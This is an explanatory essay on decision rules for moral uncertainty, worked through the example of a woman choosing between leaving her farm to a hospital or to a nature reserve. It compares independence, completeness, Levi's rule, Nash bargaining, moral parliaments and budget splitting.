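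For the farm, suppose the woman can freely adopt any range of credences in value 1 that is 0.5 wide. If she gives to the hospital, she adopts the range from 0.5 to 1, and the gift is worth at least 0.6. If she gives to the reserve, she adopts the range from 0 to 0.5, with the same result. For the toss she needs a single range, and the toss is worth 0.4 whichever range she adopts. As long as nobody offers her a toss, she chooses exactly like an expected utility maximiser with a credence of 0.5 in each value.

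| How the agent assesses a toss | Either outright gift | Fair toss |
|---|---|---|
| As a whole, as Raiffa does | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Each result separately | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Saito's formula with δ = ½ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ke and Zhang's model with two half-ranges | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Akita and Nakamura's model with a free choice of range | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Akita and Nakamura also identify a drawback of liking early tosses. An agent may prefer one option to each of two others, yet prefer a coin toss between those two to the first option. The maximin agent does this when she chooses the coin toss over the park, and whichever way the coin lands, she gets a gift she likes less than the park.

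### Whether a value hypothesis is like a hidden ball

The woman's uncertainty fits the urn model closely in one respect. If both values share a common scale, the hospital is like a bet that pays 1 under value 1 and 0.2 under value 2, the reserve is like a bet with those payoffs reversed, and all the arithmetic is the same.

The timing is harder to apply to the value question. A ball is drawn from the urn at a particular moment, before or after the toss, but no comparable event makes wild nature matter. If there is a correct answer, it was presumably correct before the woman found her coin, as if the ball had already been drawn and hidden. Saito regards the separate assessment as more sensible when the bettor thinks the draw comes after the toss, which is not the woman's position.

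The maximin rule gives her a related reason to assess the toss as a whole. When she takes the lower number on each side of the coin, she uses value 2 for heads and value 1 for tails, but no single answer to the value question makes both sides bad. If she instead applies the same answer to both sides and takes the worst case, she gets 0.6. This seems to me the best argument for the maximin agent's toss, although it depends on there being an answer that the coin can't influence.

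That condition fails when the uncertainty is about future tastes. Someone who chooses between two cities by tossing a coin may come to love or resent whichever one she moves to. Her taste then forms after the toss and partly because of it, so she should assess each result by the tastes it is likely to produce.

Another difference is that a bettor who doubts whether the urn is half red can watch a hundred draws and revise her estimate, while the woman can revise her credences only by further reflection or argument, and no one will ever settle a bet on the answer. This makes it easier to believe that her credences are unreliable, but she may never find out whether she needed to hedge against them.

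### Information about values and about the coin

If the woman learned which value is correct before giving the farm away, the score of her best plan under the geometric rule would rise from 0.61 to 1. If utility is proportional to the amount of land, she would give up as much as 39% of the land to find out. Under the linear rule, under which the hospital scores 0.68, she would give up at most 32%.

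Imperfect information helps too. Suppose an adviser identifies the correct value 80% of the time, whichever it is. If the adviser names value 1, the agent's credence in it rises to 86%, and she gives the farm to the hospital outright. If the adviser names value 2, her credence in value 1 falls to 27%, and she tosses a coin that gives the hospital a 16% chance of getting the farm. This plan scores 0.81 when assessed in advance.

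For an expected utility maximiser, free information is never harmful. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic proof in 1967. Let m be a message the agent might receive and E(a|m) the expected utility of option a after that message. Then

Σ P(m)·max E(a|m) ≥ max Σ P(m)·E(a|m).

The left-hand side is the agent's expected utility if it hears the message and then picks the best option. The right-hand side is its expected utility if it has to pick one option for all messages. The left can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore the message. The proof requires a plan's value to be the average of its values after each message, which is not true under the geometric rule.

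Suppose a notary tosses a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 65%. On heads, the hospital gets the farm. On tails, the farm goes to the one recipient the woman has named on a form. If she fills in the form without knowing the result, she names the reserve, and the plan scores 0.61. If she first learns that the coin has landed tails, and she considers only what can still happen, she compares two outright gifts. The hospital scores 0.53 and the reserve 0.38, so she names the hospital. The hospital then gets the farm whichever way the coin lands, and the plan scores 0.53.

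A sophisticated agent foresees this and asks the notary not to tell her. She would give up about 14% of the land to avoid finding out. Under the linear rule, she would name the hospital either way, so the news would have no value to her.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that every violation of independence leads to a case like this. Take an agent with the preferences that Gustafsson's pump exploits. It prefers L to M, but it prefers pM + (1−p)N to pL + (1−p)N. In the notary's case, L and N are the hospital, M is the reserve and p is 0.35. Before choosing between the two mixtures, the agent can find out for free whether the event with probability p has occurred. If it learns that the event has occurred, it will choose L. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the mixture with L, and the agent declines because it prefers the other mixture.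 An agent that never declines free information must therefore satisfy independence.

People have other reasons to avoid information, such as fear of bad news or of responsibility. Wakker sets these aside by requiring that the news leave the agent's desires unchanged. In a reply to Wakker's article, David Kelsey questions whether this requirement is reasonable. He imagines a test for a gene that causes death at around 40. Someone may refuse the test because she doesn't want to live with the knowledge, even if the result would change none of her options. Wakker answers that she should be indifferent to taking the test if the result affects neither her actions nor her utilities. He suspects that in Kelsey's example it does affect her utilities.

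Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, narrows Wakker's result to the claim that an agent that violates independence will refuse some free information, but not necessarily all of it. In Wakker's set-up, one chance event decides the outcome of both mixtures. If each mixture had its own coin, an agent that violates independence might welcome news of how both had landed, because it could then pick the mixture with the better result.

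Wakker stresses that he assumes only that the agent foresees its later choice, not that it approves of that choice in advance. But he also assumes that, once informed, the agent chooses between L and M as if nothing else had ever been possible, which is separability again. A resolute woman can let the notary tell her that the coin has landed tails, name the reserve anyway and keep her 0.61. Wakker admits that his defence may look circular, and suggests reading it partly as a proposal about what decision theorists should assume.

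Irving LaValle, another of the commentators, points out that the resolute woman would instead need a plan covering everything in the future that she cares about before she could be confident in a decision about the farm. An expected utility maximiser can cut a decision tree short and replace everything beyond that point with a single number, but an agent that violates independence can't do this safely, because the value of a later choice depends on the rest of the tree.

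## Keeping independence and giving up completeness

The woman has trouble with fees, plans and unwelcome news because she ranks every lottery against every other in a way that violates independence. She could instead keep independence and leave some lotteries unranked. If she can't settle whether human welfare or wild nature is what matters, she may not think the hospital better than the reserve, worse, or equally good. The two gifts are then unranked, which violates completeness, the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

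Being unranked is different from being equally good. If the gifts were equally good, an extra hectare for the hospital would make that gift the better one, but if they are unranked, she may still be unable to rank them after the addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that people often leave very different options unranked because finding a common measure for them can be too taxing.

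Even if her preferences are incomplete, independence rules out strictly preferring the coin toss to both gifts. Suppose she strictly prefers ½A + ½B to A. Since A is the same as ½A + ½A, both sides contain a half chance of A, and independence implies that she prefers B to A. If she also strictly prefers the toss to B, the same reasoning implies that she prefers A to B. She can't strictly prefer each gift to the other, so she can't prefer the toss to both. She may still toss a coin, since she has no preference against it.

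### Ranking lotteries by unanimity

An agent with several utility functions can rank lotteries by unanimity, so that one lottery is at least as good as another only if every function agrees. The game theorist Robert Aumann studied incomplete preferences of this kind in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the standard theorem in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, gives the version for finitely many outcomes, which has three conditions:

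1. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and preferences are transitive.
2. Preferences satisfy independence.
3. For any lotteries K, L, M and N, the values of p at which pK + (1−p)L is at least as good as pM + (1−p)N form a closed set.

Preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set W of utility functions such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when E_u(L) ≥ E_u(M) for every u in W.

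The proof relies mainly on independence, which implies that whether a change in the probabilities is an improvement doesn't depend on where it starts. Suppose moving from M to L changes the probabilities by the same amounts as moving from M′ to L′. Then ½L + ½M′ and ½L′ + ½M are the same lottery. If L is at least as good as M, independence implies that ½L + ½M′ is at least as good as ½M + ½M′. So ½L′ + ½M is at least as good as ½M′ + ½M, and removing the common half shows that L′ is at least as good as M′. In the probability triangle, an expected utility maximiser's improvements from any point fill a half-plane on one side of an indifference line. An agent with incomplete preferences has a narrower wedge of improvements, with the same shape at every point. This wedge is the overlap of several half-planes, each corresponding to a utility function in W.

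The theorem also holds for countably many outcomes, with a suitable continuity condition, but Leonetti shows that it fails for uncountably many outcomes if each lottery has only finitely many prizes. The set W is unique except for changes that don't affect unanimity, such as rescaling a function or adding an average of two others. So, as with the maximin rule, we can't tell from the woman's preferences whether she has only two value hypotheses or also considers averages of them.

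Leonetti notes that the cautious model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues follows from the theorem. The cautious agent's confident comparisons form an incomplete ranking of this kind. The agent then completes the ranking by being cautious, and only this step violates independence.

Incompleteness can arise even when credences are precise. Suppose the woman has credences of exactly 0.6 in value 1 and 0.4 in value 2, but knows only that a unit of utility under value 1 matters between half and twice as much as a unit under value 2. The relative weight on value 1 then lies between 0.43 and 0.75. The reserve is better at the lower end and the hospital at the upper end, so the gifts are unranked. If she could narrow the ratio between the units to between 0.75 and 1.5, the weight would lie between 0.53 and 0.69, and the hospital would be better at every weight in that range.

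She might also be unsure about a fact, such as whether the hospital will go bankrupt. Nau (2006) shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that unanimity is then harder to interpret. Without completeness, the usual axioms still produce a convex set of functions, but some of these don't separate into a probability for each fact and a utility for each outcome. Nau needs a stronger axiom to guarantee that separation.

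### Levi's rule for unresolved conflict

Unanimity gives the woman no guidance when the options are unranked. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule for such cases in his 1986 book *Hard Choices*. As Harvey Lederman describes it in *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), an agent that is uncertain which value function is correct may choose an option only if at least one of its value functions ranks that option best among those available.

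Suppose the woman permits every weighted average of her two values, with weight t on value 1. The hospital scores 0.2 + 0.8t and the reserve 1 − 0.8t. The hospital is best when t is above one half and the reserve when it is below, so she may choose either. A fair toss scores 0.6 at every t and ties with both gifts when t is exactly one half, so she may toss as well. But if tossing means losing 5% of the land, the toss scores only 0.57. One of the gifts always scores at least 0.6, so Levi's rule then forbids the toss.

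Suppose she could also build a park that has utility 0.55 under both values. The park scores higher than the hospital when t is below about 0.44, and higher than the reserve when t is above about 0.56. She may therefore choose the park if the hospital or the reserve is the only alternative. If both are available, at least one of them scores higher than the park at every value of t, so Levi's rule excludes the park.

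Lederman finds it implausible that she may choose the park when only one gift is on offer, but not when both are. Levi's defender can answer that a second gift lets her toss a coin between the gifts, which she can always do in private, and that this toss beats the park. By von Neumann's theorem on zero-sum games, when the number of options is finite, one of them fails Levi's test exactly when some lottery over the others beats it under every permitted weighting. Here that lottery is the fair toss, which scores 0.6.

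*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, which Levi wrote with Schervish, Seidenfeld and others, compares his rule, which it calls E-admissibility, with maximin and maximality. Maximality excludes an option only if some single alternative beats it unanimously. The paper applies the rules to sets of probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for values. Given the hospital, the reserve and the park, maximin selects only the park, maximality allows all three, and E-admissibility allows only the hospital and the reserve.

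### Seidenfeld's comparison

Most theorists who wanted to accommodate the Allais choices gave up independence. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, argued that they had given up the wrong axiom. Ordering requires an agent to rank all its options, so it includes completeness. On his account, giving up independence leads to incoherence over a sequence of choices, while giving up ordering in Levi's way does not.

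The argument relies on a substitution principle, which Rabinowicz (2000) examines in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*. Under this principle, if an agent is indifferent between two options at a later point in a decision tree, swapping one for the other there should not affect whether a plan is admissible.

The geometric rule violates this principle. Suppose the woman has equal credences, so that each outright gift scores 0.45 and she is indifferent between them. She can build the park now, which scores 0.55, or toss a fair coin. On heads, the hospital gets the farm. On tails, she can give it to the reserve or let creditors take it, and she would choose the reserve. Tossing the coin therefore gives each gift an even chance, which scores 0.60, so she tosses it. Now suppose the hospital replaces the reserve on the tails branch. On its own, the hospital is exactly as good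 to her as the reserve. But the toss now leads to the hospital either way and scores 0.45, so she builds the park.

An agent that ranks by unanimity avoids this. It is indifferent between two options only if every permitted weighting gives them the same score, so swapping one for the other in a plan doesn't change the plan's score under any of those weightings. The agent doesn't rank the hospital and the reserve against each other, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

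The obvious objection is that the substitution principle already assumes what Seidenfeld wants to prove, since a woman who cares about the whole lottery doesn't think the two gifts are equally good on tails. Rabinowicz recounts that Seidenfeld tried to answer this objection with an independent proof of the principle. Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that the proof was invalid, and Seidenfeld replied that it covers only agents whose preferences are stable throughout the decision. In a later note, Rabinowicz tried to clarify what stability means.

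The history-dependent woman's ranking of complete plans never changes, so in one sense her preferences are stable. But her preference between the two gifts on tails differs from her preference between them when nothing else is at stake. If stability excludes that difference, it amounts to separability, which she rejects. Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) describes an agent of this type, the "wise" chooser, that uses foresight but may also adjust its preferences to the plan it has adopted. Such an agent can violate independence and avoid dynamic inconsistency, but it has to give up Seidenfeld's principle.

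McClennen and Hammond both criticised Seidenfeld's article. According to the journal's *Editors' Note* (1988), McClennen preferred to give up independence and keep ordering, while Hammond opposed any weakening of expected utility theory. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* compares Levi's theory with cumulative prospect theory, which relaxes independence. The paper criticises Hammond's argument but builds a related one, in which an agent that violates the axioms faces a sure loss. Seidenfeld's argument is important for people who don't think sure losses matter, because it concerns the coherence of the agent's plans.

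### Negative Dominance

Under unanimity, the hospital is not better than the park, because value 2 rates it at only 0.2. The reserve is not better either, because value 1 rates it below the park. But a fair toss between the hospital and the reserve has an expected utility of 0.6 under both values, so it is better than the park. Surprisingly, the woman would choose the toss over the park even though she prefers neither of its prizes to the park.

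This violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance, which applies to people who care about lotteries only for their prizes. If such a person prefers one lottery to another, the principle requires them to prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

Lederman's example is Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. She can't rank what she has now against gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, or against gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. A fair coin toss between these trades gives her an average gain of one marble and one matchstick, and she would happily accept one of each as a gift.

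Independence leads to the same preference as averaging, but from much weaker assumptions. Lederman found this after at first rejecting the averaging. Averages can seem misleading here because Mira will never receive the average, only one of two trades that she doesn't prefer to what she has. We can write each prize as a pair, with the change in matchsticks first and the change in marbles second.

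1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is as good to Mira as keeping what she has, and so is the same gamble with marbles. By independence, so is the roll of a four-sided die with prizes (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each replacement only adds things she likes, so the new roll is better than what she has.
3. The prizes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of either is as good as their average, (−2, 4). In the same way, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2). By independence, the new roll is as good as a fair toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2).

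These are the two trades, so the toss between them is better than what Mira has. Someone with preferences like hers must therefore give up Negative Dominance or independence.

The first way out keeps independence. Mira then needs a reason other than its prizes to prefer the toss, and Lederman asks what that could be. One candidate is ex ante Pareto, which favors the toss because it is better in expectation for both marbles and matchsticks. Lederman replies that this principle is attractive when applied to people, who have interests, but much less so when applied to abstract dimensions of value. The same objection applies to the woman's value hypotheses, which have no claims on the farm.

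He thinks there is a better explanation if one option is always at least as good as the other and it is merely indeterminate which. Then it could be settled that the toss is better than what Mira has, and that one of the two trades is too, without being settled which trade. This explanation fits the woman better than it fits Mira, because if one of the woman's values is correct, one of the gifts really is better than the park and she just doesn't know which. But someone who believes that two lives or two gifts can be truly incomparable can't use this explanation.

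The second way out keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. Lederman shows that this is consistent with a fairly strong theory that includes two rules. If a lottery's prizes can all be ranked against each other, the lottery is as good as its average. An agent also prefers any lottery that stochastically dominates another, which roughly means that, for any standard, it gives at least as good a chance of meeting that standard. Neither rule requires Mira to prefer the toss, because she can't rank its prizes.

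The violation of independence is hard to justify on the usual grounds. People who defend the Allais choices say that an agent may be averse to risk, but Mira isn't, and she would still have to violate independence. Weakening independence to betweenness blocks the proof, because betweenness supports the first step but not the third. Lederman doesn't know whether betweenness is consistent with the rest of his theory.

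Giving up completeness while keeping independence also doesn't help someone who wants to prefer tossing a coin. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a toss between A and B to both of them. Negative Dominance applied to the toss and A requires the agent to prefer B to A, and applied to the toss and B it requires the opposite. Every strict preference for mixing therefore violates Negative Dominance. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the geometric rule violates it more blatantly than unanimity does. The geometric rule scores the park at 0.55, the hospital at 0.53 and the reserve at 0.38, but ranks a toss between the hospital and the reserve above the park. An agent who follows this rule chooses the toss despite preferring the park to both prizes, whereas the unanimous agent has no preference between the park and either prize.

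Lederman takes the puzzle as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that rational preferences have to be complete. He thinks that if Mira knows two outcomes are truly incomparable and nothing else is at stake, it would be odd to insist that she form a preference between them. He also points out that comparisons between gambles can be messier than comparisons between their prizes. For example, it may be hard to say what a casino bet is worth, but that gives us no reason to doubt how we count dollar bills. He remains undecided between this and the other ways out of the puzzle.

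### Money pumps for completeness

An agent with unranked options may also give something up and get nothing in return. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested such a case in 1997. In the farm example, suppose the woman's will leaves the farm to the hospital. Her lawyer offers to change the recipient to the reserve, and she agrees, since she has no preference against it. He then offers to change it back for 5% of the land. The smaller gift to the hospital has utility 0.95 under value 1 and 0.19 under value 2, so it too is unranked against the reserve, and she may agree again. If she does, she will have given up 5% of the land, and the hospital will still be the recipient.

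Gustafsson claims in *Money-Pump Arguments* that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. But the pump for completeness is weaker than the one for independence in that it never forces the woman to lose land. She may accept both offers, but she may also decline either one, whereas the geometric agent who re-evaluates after the toss strictly prefers to pay for another toss.

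She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having turned down the full gift to the hospital, she refuses the smaller one and leaves the farm to the reserve. Gustafsson's sunk-cost objection to resolute choice also applies to this policy. But the policy is much less demanding than resolute choice, because she has no preference between the reserve and the smaller gift.

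The policy is not enough when chance intervenes. Suppose she has tossed the coin, and whichever gift wins, the lawyer offers to replace it with the park. The park is unranked against either gift, so she may accept whether the coin lands heads or tails. If she would accept either way, she gets 0.55 under both values, although refusing either way would have given her an expected 0.6. Levi's rule permits the same mistake, because she compares the park with only one gift at a time. Giving up completeness avoids the incoherence Seidenfeld describes, but his contrast is less sharp than it appears, because an agent can still reach a bad overall plan through choices that are each permissible.

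She can always avoid this by picking one weighting, such as 0.55 on value 1, and using it for every choice. She then maximises expected utility, so she never follows a plan that is worse than another according to every value. She also never acts against a unanimous preference, because such a preference must hold under all the relevant weightings, including the one she picked. However, the weighting is arbitrary, and by using it throughout she behaves as if her preferences were complete.

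### The same choices under both approaches

The table compares the geometric rule, which violates independence, with two rules that keep the unanimous ranking. The geometric agent has credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other two rules permit every weighting of the values. The agent has no other options, so in the last row she can't toss for free.

| Options | Geometric rule | Unanimity (maximality) | Levi's rule |
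|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or reserve | Hospital | Either | Either |
| Hospital or fair toss | Toss | Either | Either |
| Hospital or park | Park | Either | Either |
| Fair toss or park | Toss | Toss | Toss |
| Hospital, reserve or park | Park | Any | Hospital or reserve |
| Hospital, reserve or a fair toss for 5% of the land | Toss | Any | Hospital or reserve |

Unanimity settles only one of the six choices, while the geometric rule settles all of them. This is a serious drawback for someone who has to dispose of a farm, especially if she has evidence that human welfare is more likely to be what matters. She could use that evidence to narrow the range of weightings, but the more she narrows it, the closer she comes to the linear rule.

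Incompleteness helps when an agent makes a sequence of choices. In the two-donor case, the geometric agent chose the park over each project, although accepting both projects had higher expected utility under each value. An agent that ranks by unanimity may accept both projects, because it doesn't rank the park against either one. If it uses a single weighting, it will accept at least one project, and it has no reason to pay the notary to stay silent.

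## Decision rules for moral uncertainty compared case by case

Unanimity and Levi's rule often allow the woman to give the farm to either side, so they don't help her much in writing her will. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed rules that decide more cases. Some treat her value hypotheses like unknown facts, while others treat them like members of a parliament or parties to a negotiation. The rules differ on whether she should ever toss a coin, and some start from a lottery but don't use one to make the final choice.

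### Favourite theories and favourite options

The simplest rule is to act on the theory one finds most credible. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares this rule with its rivals using the example of choosing dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, since she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10% in one that counts all animals, which favours the curry. Her remaining 20% is in a theory that forbids eating pork but permits the other two dishes.

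If Kira acts on her favourite theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 30% + 20% = 50% chance of being permissible. The linear rule's recommendation depends on how much is at stake under each theory, but Newberry and Ord expect it to be the curry, because she loses only a little pleasure by avoiding what several of the theories regard as a serious wrong.

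None of these rules gives Kira a reason to toss a coin. The favourite-theory rule satisfies independence as long as the favourite theory does, but its verdict depends on how she counts theories. Suppose Kira has credence 0.6 in human welfare and 0.4 in wild nature, then notices that human welfare splits into two versions with credence 0.3 each. Both versions recommend giving her farm to the hospital, but wild nature is now her favourite theory, so the reserve gets it. Picking the option most likely to be right avoids this problem but, like the favourite-theory rule, ignores the stakes.

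### Theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. They adapt John Nash's solution for bargaining between people, which selects the agreement with the highest product of the parties' gains over what they would get if talks failed. In their version, each theory's gain is raised to the power of the agent's credence in it. With credence c in the first of two theories, the score of a lottery is

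(E₁ − d₁)^c · (E₂ − d₂)^(1−c).

The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) is the utility under each theory if there is no agreement. A lottery is eligible only if its utility is at least d₁ under the first theory and at least d₂ under the second. Splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the result, because their exponents add up to the original one. If d₁ and d₂ are both zero, this rule is the same as the geometric rule.

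Real negotiators can often find out what will happen if talks fail. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so they have no such outcome to discover. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the rule work well. They consider three main candidates. The worst-case point gives each theory the lowest utility it could get from the available options. The random-dictator point is a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The third is a fixed outcome, such as doing nothing.

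If theory 1 prefers A, theory 2 prefers B, and these are the only pure options, the Nash rule with the worst-case point selects A with a probability equal to the credence in theory 1, and otherwise selects B.

1. The worst case for theory 1 is B, and the worst case for theory 2 is A. In a lottery that gives A with probability p, theory 1 therefore gains p times the utility difference it sees between A and B, and theory 2 gains 1 − p times the difference it sees.
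2. These two differences only multiply the score by a constant. The best p is therefore the one that maximises p^c · (1−p)^(1−c), or equivalently its logarithm, c·log p + (1−c)·log(1−p).
3. The slope of the logarithm is c/p − (1−c)/(1−p). It is positive when p is below c, zero when p equals c and negative when p is above c, so the best p is c.

In the farm example with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the geometric rule gave the hospital a 65% chance of getting the farm. The disagreement point there is that creditors take the farm, which has utility 0 under both values. With the worst-case point, each value starts from 0.2 instead, and the hospital's chance falls to 60%. In general, if both values start from d, the rule gives the hospital a chance of 0.65 − 0.25d, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If the alternative to an agreement were a disaster with utility −1.4 under both values, the hospital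 would get the farm for certain, as under the linear rule.

An uneven disagreement point has a bigger effect. Suppose that if the woman does nothing, the farm turns into scrubland, with utility 0 under value 1 and 0.6 under value 2. If she uses this as the disagreement point, the hospital's chance drops to 20%. This would make sense between people, because someone who loses little when talks fail can hold out for more. But it is hard to see why wild nature should get a higher chance merely because doing nothing has a fairly high utility under value 2.

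The Nash rule violates independence because it ranks the 60% lottery above both outright gifts. Under the worst-case point, each gift leaves one value with no gain, so both gifts score zero, while the lottery scores about 0.41. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't regard this as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from the linear rule must violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory. A more practical problem is that the two gifts tie at zero whatever the woman's credences are. If she were 99% sure of value 1 and couldn't toss a coin, the rule would still give her no reason to prefer the hospital.

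### Adding a compromise

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a case with a good compromise. In the original farm example, each gift has utility 1 under one value and 0 under the other. Suppose the woman can also build a park with utility 0.7 under both values. The three options then have utilities (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1).

If the two values share a unit, the linear rule gives the hospital a score of c, the park 0.7 and the reserve 1 − c, where c is her credence in human welfare. The park is best when c is between 0.3 and 0.7, with a tie at each end. She should give the farm to the hospital if c is above 0.7 and to the reserve if c is below 0.3.

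Under the Nash rule, the worst-case point is zero for both values. A lottery that gives the hospital probability q and the park the rest has expected utilities

E₁ = 0.7 + 0.3q and E₂ = 0.7(1 − q).

Since 0.3(1 − q) equals 1 − E₁, E₂ is a fixed multiple of 1 − E₁. The score is therefore highest when E₁ is as close to c as possible. But E₁ can't fall below 0.7 on this side of the park, so the best q is zero until her credence exceeds 0.7. The same argument applies to lotteries between the park and the reserve. The Nash rule, like the linear rule, therefore ranks the park best for credences from 0.3 to 0.7.

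Outside that range the two rules disagree. If her credence in human welfare is 0.8, the linear rule recommends the hospital outright, while the Nash rule recommends a one-third chance of the hospital and a two-thirds chance of the park. At 0.95, the Nash rule still gives the hospital only an 83% chance. The Nash rule thus randomizes when she is fairly confident, but not when her doubt is greatest, because a good compromise is available then.

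### Rules that begin with a lottery

Newberry and Ord prefer a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate before they vote. Under proportional chances voting, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small minority affects the expected result, and the majority has a reason to bargain with it.

With only the hospital and the reserve to choose from, the woman's delegates have nothing to trade, and they vote 60 to 40 for the hospital. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide, but that the option with the most votes wins. They don't want her to act on an option with little support merely because it won a draw. The hospital therefore gets the farm.

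Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, model moral theories as traders in a market. Each theory owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and the theories make a contract only if both gain. The disagreement point is what happens if each uses its share as it likes. Where several contracts are possible, the traders maximise the product of their gains, with equal exponents because the credences have already determined the shares.

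For cases where a resource, such as a farm, can't be divided into shares, Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two versions of their theory. In the first, each moral theory owns lottery tickets, and the winning theory determines the choice, subject to any contracts. In the second, the agent works out what that lottery would be and takes its most probable result. Under the first version, someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would push him with probability 10%. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they leave open which version is better.

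When the park is available and her credence is 0.6, the lottery would give value 1 an expected 0.6 and value 2 an expected 0.4. The park gives each of them 0.7, so both sides of the parliament prefer it and agree on it. In the market, value 1 has the stronger position and can get slightly more than the park would give it. If contracts may include lotteries, the best contract gives the hospital a 5% chance and the park a 95% chance.

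At a credence of 0.8, the lottery already gives value 1 an expected 0.8, so the park alone is not enough for it. Both sides still gain if the hospital's chance is between 33% and 71% and the park gets the rest. The market contract is about 52% hospital and 48% park, which gives value 2 an expected 0.33 instead of 0.2. But in the second version the woman chooses the most probable result, the hospital, and value 2 gets nothing. The same can happen in the parliament if the delegates agree to give the hospital more than half the votes. Removing the final lottery can therefore cancel the weaker side's gains from bargaining.

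| Rule | Two gifts, credence 0.6 | With the park, credence 0.6 | With the park, credence 0.8 | Can prefer a toss to both gifts | Satisfies independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, common scale | Hospital | Park | Hospital | No | Yes |
| Favourite theory | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | No | Yes |
| Nash rule, worst-case point | Hospital 60%, reserve 40% | Park | Hospital 33%, park 67% | Yes | No |
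| Parliament, most votes win | Hospital | Park | Hospital or park, depending on the deal | No | In pairwise choices |
| Market with lottery tickets | Hospital 60%, reserve 40% | Hospital 5%, park 95% | Hospital 52%, park 48% | Yes | No |
| Market, most probable result | Hospital | Park | Hospital | No | In pairwise choices |

The entry "in pairwise choices" covers cases where the parliament compares only two options. Each delegate who prefers one of them still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third lottery, so the vote doesn't change. But Newberry and Ord acknowledge that such pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, as the majority votes on Brandl and Brandt's three budget proposals did. The market version that takes the most probable result has the same problem. These rules avoid the toss, but they may not produce a consistent ranking to which the independence axiom could apply.

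Newberry and Ord also hope that a parliament will find compromises the linear rule can't recommend. If the park had utility 0.45 under both values, no weighting of the values would make it best, because one of the gifts would always score at least 0.5. They think such an option could still be better than either extreme. But if bargaining is backed by a lottery and credences are equal, delegates who maximize expected utility would reject the park, along with any other compromise that gives them less than the 0.5 they expect from the lottery.

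### Dividing a budget

The woman tosses a coin because she can't divide the farm. Donors can divide their money, and many who are unsure about values feel drawn to do so. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently in line with this approach.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Each theory holds that a dollar does five times as much good at its own preferred cause. If h% of the money goes to health, the gift scores 260 + 0.8h under the linear rule, so all of it should go to health. Under the Nash rule with the worst-case point, 60% should go to health and 40% to future generations.

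But under the Nash rule, the donor could just as well toss a weighted coin and give the whole sum to one cause. On both theories, value is linear in money, so a 60% share of the sum has the same expected value as a 60% chance of all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin. Such people want some money to reach each cause, which a coin toss can't guarantee, so the popularity of splitting is poor evidence for tossing a coin.

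Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention one defence of the coin, which is that if many donors each toss one, the total ends up divided between the causes anyway. They reply that this uses an answer to moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, which should be a separate question. In any case, the woman can't use this defence unless many other people are leaving farms at the same time.

The two methods give different results when each extra dollar does less good than the last. Suppose a share x of the budget is worth √x under the health theory, while value under the other theory is proportional to its share. Under the health theory, a guaranteed 60% share is then worth 0.77, but a 60% chance of the whole budget is worth only 0.6. Even the linear rule would now split the money, giving 56% to health if the two theories are measured on the same scale.

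Lloyd objects that the Nash rule penalises the health theory for its caution. Under the random-dictator point, the theory would accept 36% of the money for certain rather than face the lottery. This weakens its bargaining position, so it gets about half the money despite its 60% credence. Lloyd gives the same figure for the worst-case point, but maximising the Nash score there gives 3/7, or about 43%. Under proportional division, the health theory gets 60% of the money and has no reason to give any of it up. The Nash rule also gives no guidance to an agent with some credence in a theory that rejects expected utility, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit.

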